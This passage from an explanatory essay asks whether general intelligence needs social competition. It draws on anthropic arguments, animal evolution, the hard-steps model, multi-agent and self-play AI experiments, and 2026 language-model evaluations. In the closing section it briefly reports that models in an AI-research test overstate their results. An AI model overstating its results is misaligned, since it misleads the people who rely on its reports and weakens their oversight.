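Shulman uses a radio show to explain the appeal of self-indication. The host tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. On this view, existing is like getting the call. A critic can reply that people who don't get a call still exist, whereas nobody was waiting to exist.

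The self-indication assumption also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made their hard scenario a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. Anyone who accepted it and gave even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of that universe. The assumption doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible, though, because humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of aliens. Both observations fit better if intelligence is somewhat difficult to evolve.

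Neither assumption settles whether general intelligence needs social competition. Intelligence could be common in the universe because social animals are common, and it might still depend on them. It could also be rare only because life rarely begins, which is a problem AI developers don't have to solve. For AI, it matters which steps toward intelligence were difficult, and evidence from Earth's history can help identify them.

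### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that every ability we needed evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. If a complex brain were so improbable that only one planet in a million produced one, we would still find one in our own line, but we would not expect to find another in the octopus.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, and they solve puzzles and carry shells to use as shelters. According to *Time in mind*, their relatives the cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure that mammals use for such memories.

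Crows are closer relatives, and our last common ancestor with them lived some 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists elephants, whales and certain birds among the animals that came to resemble apes in mental and social abilities despite having very different brains.

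Researchers long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited the circuits behind these abilities from a common ancestor. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on studies that followed brain cells through development in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits of birds and mammals looked much alike, but they formed at different times, in a different order and in different parts of the embryo. The best explanation is that the circuits evolved separately. But mice, chickens and humans do share some inherited stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop.

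Only some of these cases bear on social competition. Crows and elephants lead complicated social lives, so they can't show that an animal could become intelligent without a social life. Octopuses and cuttlefish are better evidence, and *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* cites their learning and memory against the idea that intelligence requires a social life. Consistent with this, Basava and colleagues found that brain size in these animals correlates with habitat rather than sociality.

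Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, distrust claims that the same intelligence evolved repeatedly. Researchers ask whether crows are like apes, but never the reverse. Barton and Barrett think such comparisons start from human abilities and ignore how much an animal's mind depends on its body and senses. An octopus that opens a jar may therefore be doing something quite unlike human problem-solving. This is a good reason not to treat octopus intelligence as an early stage of ours, but the objection matters less if general intelligence means being able to solve many kinds of problems by any method.

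Shulman and Bostrom also worry that the octopus's way of solving problems may be a dead end, like the methods of chess programs. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans could also have had a lucky feature that its descendants inherited. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. An equally obscure feature of early nerve cells might have made later intelligence possible, and might have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

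Ngo responds to evidence from other animals by arguing that they share many conditions with humans, as well as ancestry. Elephants, for example, evolved on the same planet, with much the same climate, predators and plants. An asteroid impact ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and if large-brained mammals and birds could evolve only after that, elephants and crows benefited from the same luck as humans.

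Ngo also draws no strong conclusion from the fact that elephants did not reach human abilities, because if elephants had developed those abilities instead of humans, they would be asking why primates had not.

His answer is weaker for octopuses than for elephants. Octopuses share Earth's chemistry and early nerve cells with us, but they live in the sea, mostly alone, and their bodies are very different from ours. They don't have large groups, long childhoods or teaching, so they are useful evidence about the social conditions on Ngo's list. They can't show that intelligence would arise in most environments, because Earth has had so many animal lineages that a few could succeed even if the odds were poor for each.

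### The timing of the major steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and on current estimates the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Carter saw no reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as a star keeps a planet habitable. If it usually took far less time, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far more, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late, as Earth did.

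Carter suggested that our ancestors had passed one or two hard steps. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as an essential one that was "against the odds within the allowed time". Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of how such steps would look to the survivors. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if all five open. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In one successful run, the last three took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. We can't tell from these times which lock was hardest, and a lock that normally took a million years would look much the same.

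Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average timing on the lucky planets that pass all *n* hard steps:

time of step *m* = *m* × habitable lifetime / (*n* + 1)

With four hard steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, the steps come at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, and the last is close to when humans appeared. With many more steps, we should have appeared nearer the end. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The same calculation gives about 1% for 20 steps. The timing therefore limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was.

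*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented others from following. Early life, for example, eventually added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Humans may similarly have displaced other hominins that were on the way to comparable abilities, though researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

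Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to how slowly Earth's environment changed. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. If each step followed fairly soon after the environment allowed it, nothing improbable had to happen. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

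In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) replies that they rely too much on coincidence. The major steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time the planet has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. He also thinks something must explain why we see no other civilizations. The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because some researchers, including Hanson and Watson, have used it to test which events count as hard steps.

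Watson accepts part of the alternative. He adds about 1.5 billion years of delays, when the next step had to wait for living things to slowly change the air and climate. That reduces the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. The origin of life need not be one of them. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, puts the odds at about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets, after allowing for the selection effect.

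Watson counts the emergence of humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen levels can't explain most of that delay. But a step that usually takes a few hundred million years, which would not be hard in Carter's sense, would explain the delay just as well.

The model is more informative about the ancestral environment. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps in all, and the last was the emergence of humans, the chance that any of the other three also fell in that period is only about 0.4%. This is evidence against any account in which several extremely improbable events made hominins intelligent, but not against a combination of fairly ordinary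 conditions, such as group hunting, cooked food and long childhoods.

The one remaining step could still have been extremely unlikely, and we can't identify it from timing. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers symbolic language as a candidate. If language was that step, AI developers can skip it. We also can't use timing to detect a step that a planet gets only one chance at. If the first nervous systems to evolve usually filled every niche and could never support general intelligence, most planets would get stuck early, and the dates of evolutionary steps on the few that didn't would look normal.

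### How far the necessity claim moves

Octopuses are evidence against the claim that moderate intelligence requires group life. The selection effect doesn't weaken that evidence much, because humans could have evolved on a planet without octopuses. But octopuses still compete for food and mates and escape predators, so they don't show that an animal could become intelligent without any rivals. Group life might still be necessary for human-level abilities.

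Humans are the only species known to have reached human-level intelligence, and they happen to be social. Suppose that half of the lineages with any chance of reaching that level were social. The species that reached it was then certain to be social if social life is necessary, and had a 50% chance of being social if social life makes no difference. Finding that humans are social therefore favours necessity by only two to one, so someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that social life is necessary should raise that to about 33%.

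## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Most experiments with competing AI agents use self-play, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players and some strategies that surprised the researchers. But none of the best-known agents trained this way from scratch became good at a wide range of unrelated tasks.

### Superhuman at one game

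*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It was given the rules and began with random moves. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, the program uses these to search through likely continuations, which picks out good moves better than the network does alone. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search results and its predicted outcome comes closer to the actual one. The improved network then plays both sides of the next games, so each side always faces an equally strong opponent.

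AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it rediscovered the 12 openings that human players use most.

AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Each network learned from about 2.9 billion training examples, all from its own game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong, which is true only of the learning method. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero had to start from scratch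 to learn anything new.

Competition took AlphaZero from random moves to superhuman play without making it generally intelligent. One likely reason is that a chess opponent poses harder problems as it improves, but they are still only chess problems.

### Boxes, ramps and hiding places

Rivals can pose more varied problems when their world contains objects. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider scored +1 at every moment when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The agents got no reward for touching objects.

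*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six stages of strategy:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place.
3. Some 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the shelter walls.
4. Another 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.
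5. After 380 million games in all, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

This is a clear case of an autocurriculum, because each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the researchers hadn't known some of these strategies were possible in their simulation. But progress was slow and wasn't guaranteed. At a minute each, 380 million games would have taken more than 700 years. When OpenAI updated the networks using smaller batches of experience, the agents didn't reach the fourth stage within the number of games allowed.

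OpenAI also trained agents in the same world without the game, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose. OpenAI concluded that competition is a more promising way to produce skills that people would recognise as useful. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents trained without the game had no reason to build a shelter. A better comparison would be to train hiders against seekers that never learned anything new.

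The researchers then had the hide-and-seek agents practise five new tasks, and compared them with the explorers and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five. Competition had led them to discover tool use, and they could move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but OpenAI notes that they couldn't use that skill elsewhere without a lot more training.

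### A universe of small games

Two years later, DeepMind tried to get more general agents by varying the game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world where a program generates landscapes, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent without being seen. Some tasks set players against each other, some require cooperation, and some have goals an agent can reach alone.

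Most of these tasks would teach a given agent nothing, because they are too easy or too hard. So Stooke and colleagues had the agent try each proposed task ten times and compared its scores with those of a player that moved at random. They used a task for training only if the random player did badly and the agent usually beat the random player but rarely scored high. As the agent improved, the tasks that passed this test changed. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which learned from the best agent of the previous generation and played against earlier agents.

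Each agent in the final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes. These agents scored in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never met in training. Scoring is a low bar, because an agent only had to satisfy its goal for one of the 900 time steps in a game. A stronger result is that about 30 minutes of extra training greatly improved the agents' performance on a new task, while agents that started from scratch often failed to learn it.

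XLand's agents transferred their skills better than the hide-and-seek agents did, but rivalry is only one of several possible explanations. Stooke and colleagues found that adjusting the tasks to the agent was particularly important, since training worked less well when they picked tasks at random. They also had some early generations play a kind of game against themselves, in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a goal and then for undoing it. This made the agents explore much more, even without an opponent.

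The agents were also general only within XLand. All the tasks had the same controls and physics, and the movable objects came in three colours and four shapes. DeepMind says much of the agents' behaviour looked accidental, even when it was consistent. SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent that plays games, uses the company's language model Gemini. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius says earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded.

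### Language models that play themselves

Language models have broad abilities before they ever play a game, so researchers can test whether competition improves skills the game doesn't involve. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three text games and then tested them mainly on mathematics.

The first game was tic-tac-toe. The second was Kuhn poker, a two-player game whose deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. The third game was a simple negotiation in which the players trade resources that they value differently.

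Even Kuhn poker takes some reasoning. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win or lose two. If the opponent has probability *p* of holding the jack, calling gains 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 chips on average, so calling beats folding when *p* is above 1/4. A good player therefore has to estimate how often the opponent bluffs.

In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of a game, and its instructions specify which player it is on each turn. It writes out its reasoning and then a move, and a program updates the game. At the end, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winner's text and less likely to produce the loser's. Because the model plays itself, any improvement also gives it a stronger opponent in the next game.

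SPIRAL corrects for games that favor one player. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good reasoning. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on other tests fell.

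Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions covering science and other subjects. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Training on poker alone raised the score to 43.4%. The model reached only 39.7% when it learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

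The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, improved from 23.9% to 25.9%. A model that had already learned to reason step by step improved from 60.4% to 61.8%.

Self-play may therefore have helped the base models partly by teaching them to use abilities they already had. The game results support this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model, the base model won 18.7% of games on average and the SPIRAL model won 59.5%, but an instruction-trained model won 57.6% without SPIRAL's game training.

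To explain the transfer to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for three habits of reasoning in the games and in the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, which makes sense because many mathematics problems don't involve chance. These figures are consistent with the models carrying habits over from games to mathematics, but they don't show that the models needed a rival to acquire them.

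### Why fixed opponents failed

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that didn't learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. A model trained against two existing language models improved at first and then levelled off, while self-play continued to raise reasoning scores.

One of the fixed opponents was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model won none of its games against Gemini after 16 training steps, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, it won between 50% and 53% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues think the rising win rate against Gemini shows that the model had found weaknesses in Gemini's play instead of learning to reason better. Better reasoning would also have raised the win rate, so the stronger evidence for their view is that the model's scores on the reasoning tests stopped rising.

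Self-play may work better simply because it keeps the difficulty right by matching each player with an opponent of similar skill. Training works only if the results vary, because otherwise they don't show which play was good. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 when the players are evenly matched but only about 0.05 when the model wins one game in 20.

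A challenge can also adapt to the learner without an opponent. XLand's designers adjusted the difficulty by choosing tasks, and a teacher does it by setting harder problems as a pupil improves. The failure of fixed opponents therefore shows that an adapting challenge is useful, but not that it must come from a rival. Liu and colleagues themselves mention ViGaL, a project in which a model trained on single-player visual games also improved at mathematics.

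### What stops skills from transferring

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, describe two obstacles to transferring skills from games to mathematics. The first is domain specificity. A player can win at poker by learning rules of thumb about kings and jacks, which don't help with algebra. The second is contextual stasis, which means that the rules and setting of a game stay fixed during play. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, each step can create a new subproblem, so the solver has to keep changing its goal.

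Their method uses the same three games as SPIRAL but also has GPT-4 grade the reasoning. One grade, *φ*, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for reasoning that would work elsewhere. The other, *ψ*, runs from −1 for reasoning that gets worse during the game to +1 for reasoning that deepens and adapts. The training signal is

signal = (result of the game) × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*

where the result is adjusted for the player's role, as in SPIRAL. Take a win worth +1. If the reasoning was abstract and improved during the game, the signal is 1.2. If it depended entirely on the game and got worse, the signal is −0.2, so the model learns to avoid that reasoning even though it won.

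When *ψ* is 0, the formula turns a loss worth −1 into a signal of −1 if the reasoning was fully abstract but 0 if it was tied to the game. After a loss, training therefore discourages abstract reasoning more than game-specific reasoning, which is the opposite of what Feng and colleagues want. Their results suggest that the formula's benefits outweigh this problem, at least in these games.

Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL using its published code. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model and the SPIRAL model both scored 10%, while Stratagem scored 20%. On the AMC problems, SPIRAL's score fell from 50% to 45%. Across the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used, Feng and colleagues' figures give an average gain of about 4.4 points for SPIRAL and about 10.3 for Stratagem. Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 10.5 points for SPIRAL.

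Some of these differences are probably noise, since the rise from 10% to 20% on AIME is only three problems. But SPIRAL's gain also depends a good deal on how researchers run the training and tests. Much of Stratagem's gain seems to come from the grader, which acts more like a teacher than a rival. Feng and colleagues didn't report what happens when the model gets the same kind of grading on problems it solves alone.

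### How much of the gain comes from rivalry

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, come closer to answering that question because they separate learning by example from learning by self-play. They had one language model write new two-player games and a second model write its own version of each game from the same description. They rejected any game whose two versions ever gave different results. This left 26 new games, plus the three from SPIRAL, in 336 variants.

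Their training has two stages. First, a larger model plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its written reasoning and moves. The smaller model has no opponent at this stage. It then plays against itself, as in SPIRAL. Li and colleagues also trained models on an equal amount of the larger model's reasoning about logic, spatial and mathematics problems that weren't games. They tested all the models on 13 benchmarks, with these average scores:

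| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating game reasoning | After imitating game reasoning, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the first model, imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for only 2.4. Most of the gain from imitation doesn't depend on games, because the non-game reasoning raised the score by 15.3 points. For Mistral-Nemo, non-game reasoning worked better than games and self-play combined.

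The written reasoning mattered far more than the games. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the game examples and left only the moves, the first model's score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score. A wider variety of games also helped, raising the model's score from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, with the same number of example games.

There is still a case for training on games. On mathematics, the first model scored 45.7 after imitating game reasoning and 40.6 after imitating non-game reasoning, even though 43% of the non-game examples were competition mathematics. Games also provide an endless supply of problems with clear results, and nobody has to write an answer key. But these advantages come from having many problems with checkable results, which single-player puzzles can also provide.

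The gain from self-play also depended on technical details. Li and colleagues used a new method for estimating how well a player should expect to do in each game. When they used SPIRAL's method instead, self-play raised the first model's score by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4.

Even the 2.4-point gain may not be due to rivalry. During self-play, the model practised for longer and learned from its own successes and failures, which it might also have done by solving puzzles alone. The main comparisons in *GAMESMITH* don't include a model that first imitated game reasoning and then had the same amount of reinforcement learning without an opponent, so we can't tell how much the opponent contributed.

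All these models had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they played any games. That writing included mathematics, arguments and strategic advice, and it came from people with a long social history. The experiments can therefore show whether competition improves a system that already has many abilities, but not whether competition could have produced those abilities.

### Starting without human writing

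Some recent projects described as learning from "zero data", such as R-Zero, start from pretrained language models and leave out only the human-written training problems. Experiments in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers, can start from much less. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes. Most of them did nothing useful.

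In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets another program. The two share a stretch of memory, where each can read and overwrite the other. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy runs faster. There is no command for reproduction, so a program can multiply only if it happens to contain instructions that copy it over its partner. Random mutations also change some bytes.

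Programs that could copy themselves appeared without anyone writing them. Jha and colleagues also included an instruction for stealing energy, which gives the program using it 80% of what it takes and destroys the rest. An efficient program can copy itself in 11 steps, which leaves it 13 of its 24 units of energy. If it also steals 16 units from a partner that doesn't steal, it ends up with 25.8 and the partner runs out. If both steal, each ends up with 9.8. In a single meeting, a program always ends up with more energy if it steals, but a population of programs that steal has less energy than a population that doesn't.

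Stealing nevertheless stayed rare, even when the programs met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. Programs that stole used up the energy they needed to finish copying themselves. Programs that didn't steal saved energy, ran faster in later meetings and sometimes overwrote a stealing program before it finished copying itself. By contrast, networks in the simulation by McNally, Brown and Jackson usually needed some memory to sustain cooperation.

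The energy wasted in stealing doesn't fully explain this result. When Jha and colleagues varied the share of stolen energy that the thief kept from 25% to 95%, thieves averaged between 17% and 21% of the population, with no clear trend. A simpler model suggests that timing matters. In this model, thieves take over if energy gained in a meeting helps decide which program copies itself straight afterwards, but cooperators take over if only energy saved from earlier meetings counts. Adding rivals to an environment can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how winning leads to reproduction.

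"Cooperation" here means only that a program doesn't steal energy. Honest programs still compete for space, because they reproduce by overwriting others.

Jha and colleagues then made the programs earn energy by doing arithmetic. A program could do a solo task by adding its input to a fixed number, or a joint task by adding its input to its partner's. When both partners did the joint task, each earned 20% more than when both worked alone. But if one program did the joint task first, its partner could earn still more by switching to the solo task. The programs nevertheless came to favour the joint task, especially when they could interact only with their neighbours. They solved fewer problems when free energy was plentiful, so scarcity affected their problem-solving as well as the presence of other programs.

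This experiment shows that self-copying, restraint and simple problem-solving can evolve together without human examples. The programs were far from generally intelligent, since the hardest problem they solved was adding two numbers. The result also depends on a particular machine language and on programs being able to rewrite one another, which most AI systems can't do.

### An experiment that would isolate competition

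Most of these experiments changed several things at once. An agent with a learning rival also gets problems of suitable difficulty, more variety and often more practice. To find out what the rivalry adds, researchers could train four groups of agents in the same world:

- The first group plays against opponents that are also learning.
- The second group plays against saved copies of the opponents that the first group faced, in the same order, but these copies don't learn.
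- The third group works alone on problems that a program adjusts so that each agent succeeds about half the time.
- The fourth group works with partners that are also learning and share the same reward.

All four groups would need the same starting network, amount of practice, computing power and variety of tasks. The program that adjusts the third group's problems should aim for the agent to solve half of them. It should gain nothing when the agent fails, or it would become a kind of rival. Researchers should test every agent on problems from outside its training world, many of which should have nothing to do with other agents. Skill at the training games would be weak evidence of general intelligence, since AlphaZero mastered its games but had only narrow ability.

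If the first group did better than the third on non-social problems, other agents would be providing something that well-chosen solitary problems don't. If the second group did as well as the first, the opponents' range and order would matter, but their reactions to the learner wouldn't. If the fourth group did as well as the first, the benefit could come from having companions who learn, even without conflict, which would fit the cultural accounts of human intelligence better than the Machiavellian one.

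The experiment would need many repeated runs because the effects may be small. If average scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 11 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points, the gain from self-play in *GAMESMITH*. A Stratagem run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so 44 runs of that size would take about 1,300 processor hours, which a university laboratory could afford.

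But an experiment on that scale would have to start from a pretrained language model, so it would test only whether rivals help a system that has already learned from people. To test whether rivals are necessary, researchers would have to start from random weights and use a world rich enough for general intelligence to develop. Nobody knows how to build such a world, and if all four groups failed, researchers would learn little about competition.

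A success would be more informative, especially in the third group. If an agent trained without human data or other agents became generally intelligent, the necessity claim would be false. If only the agents with rivals succeeded, competition would be necessary for that experiment's training method and world, but another method might work without it.

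## What language models show

Language models provide the largest body of evidence on whether AI needs social competition and an environment like that of our ancestors, although nobody built them to test this. They acquired a wide range of abilities without living in a group, finding food, competing for mates or growing up. They learned by predicting human writing, and then from reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct answers and responses that people prefer. People still disagree about how general these abilities are, and about whether the models depended on the ancestral environment through the people who wrote the text.

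### What the models of late 2026 can do

A single model can write software, solve hard mathematics problems, and translate and explain a contract. Models can also work as agents, which run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

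Progress has also been fast outside AI research. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

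Language models are much more general than AlphaZero, but they are not yet AGI, because people still do better at many cognitive tasks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI concluded AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs.

Inventing something new is one of language models' weak points. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test, published by Epoch AI in October, of whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye also warn that the models will overstate their results. The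 test set a high standard by comparing the models with a human success, since most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. It also used only one invention, so the 15% is a rough guide.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader test. Researchers gave agents six days, thousands of dollars and the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They spent less than half of their budget for using AI models, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers and may have preferred their own methods, but many of these faults are visible in the agents' logs.

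Language models are also weak at learning from experience, which matters more here because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that models struggle to improve at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly.

Agents that have practised mostly on short problems with clear answers might well give up too early on a long problem without a clear answer. A defender of the necessity claim could argue that the agents lack abilities that only rivals, a body or a childhood can supply, but nothing in the tests supports that explanation over simpler ones.

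### How expectations changed

Before language models succeeded, many researchers expected AI to need something closer to the ancestral environment. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until around 2020, recalled on the podcast Manifold that the company did little work on language, and that most of this work used language to steer agents in simulated worlds. The company's leaders believed that intelligence required grounded, embodied data, meaning experience of sensing and acting in a world.

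Self-play also shaped their plans. It had worked well for Go, so the next step seemed to be having agents play with one another in more complex worlds. Ngo said DeepMind's multi-agent team believed in this most strongly, and that OpenAI had a similar team for a while. The hide-and-seek and XLand experiments belong to this line of research.

Then OpenAI released GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text and could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had expected AGI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, largely because he found the hard paths hypothesis plausible. In 2020 he wrote that, because of GPT-3's generality, he now thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and he expected AGI sooner. Ngo's views shifted in the same direction.

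Ngo still doubted that text prediction would be enough. Chess programs suggest that chess doesn't require general reasoning, and he thought GPT-3's skill with language was much weaker evidence that predicting text doesn't either. Byrnes instead blamed the network's design, and expected that a different design trained on the same text could become an AGI. He doubted that transformers like GPT-3 could reason, however large they were. Shah would not rule out that larger transformers would learn to reason from text.

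Later models have supported parts of each view. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a transformer, so Byrnes was probably wrong about the design. Ngo's doubts about text prediction have held up better. Developers got much of the improvement in reasoning by adding reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This changed the training environment, as Ngo expected, but it didn't require a simulated world or other agents.

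DeepMind's old view may still prove right about efficiency. Steve Hsu, who interviewed Ngo, had the impression that the company's head, Demis Hassabis, sees today's scaling of transformers as an interim phase, and expects later systems to learn more as people do, without needing everything that humans have ever written. Ngo was sympathetic to this view. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, and acting in the world may be part of the reason. If so, grounded experience would reduce the data needed for learning, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence requires such experience.

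### Did the models inherit the ancestral environment?

The main reply to the evidence from language models is that their training text is a product of human evolution and culture. Evans and colleagues argue that models take in "social intelligence in externalized form" rather than abstract reasoning. If so, language models still depend on the social conditions of human evolution, because developers train them on the results.

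*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea by comparing these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know into one number, which people can use without understanding how anyone makes the product. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and colleagues think these human contributions explain the models' success better than the learning algorithms do.

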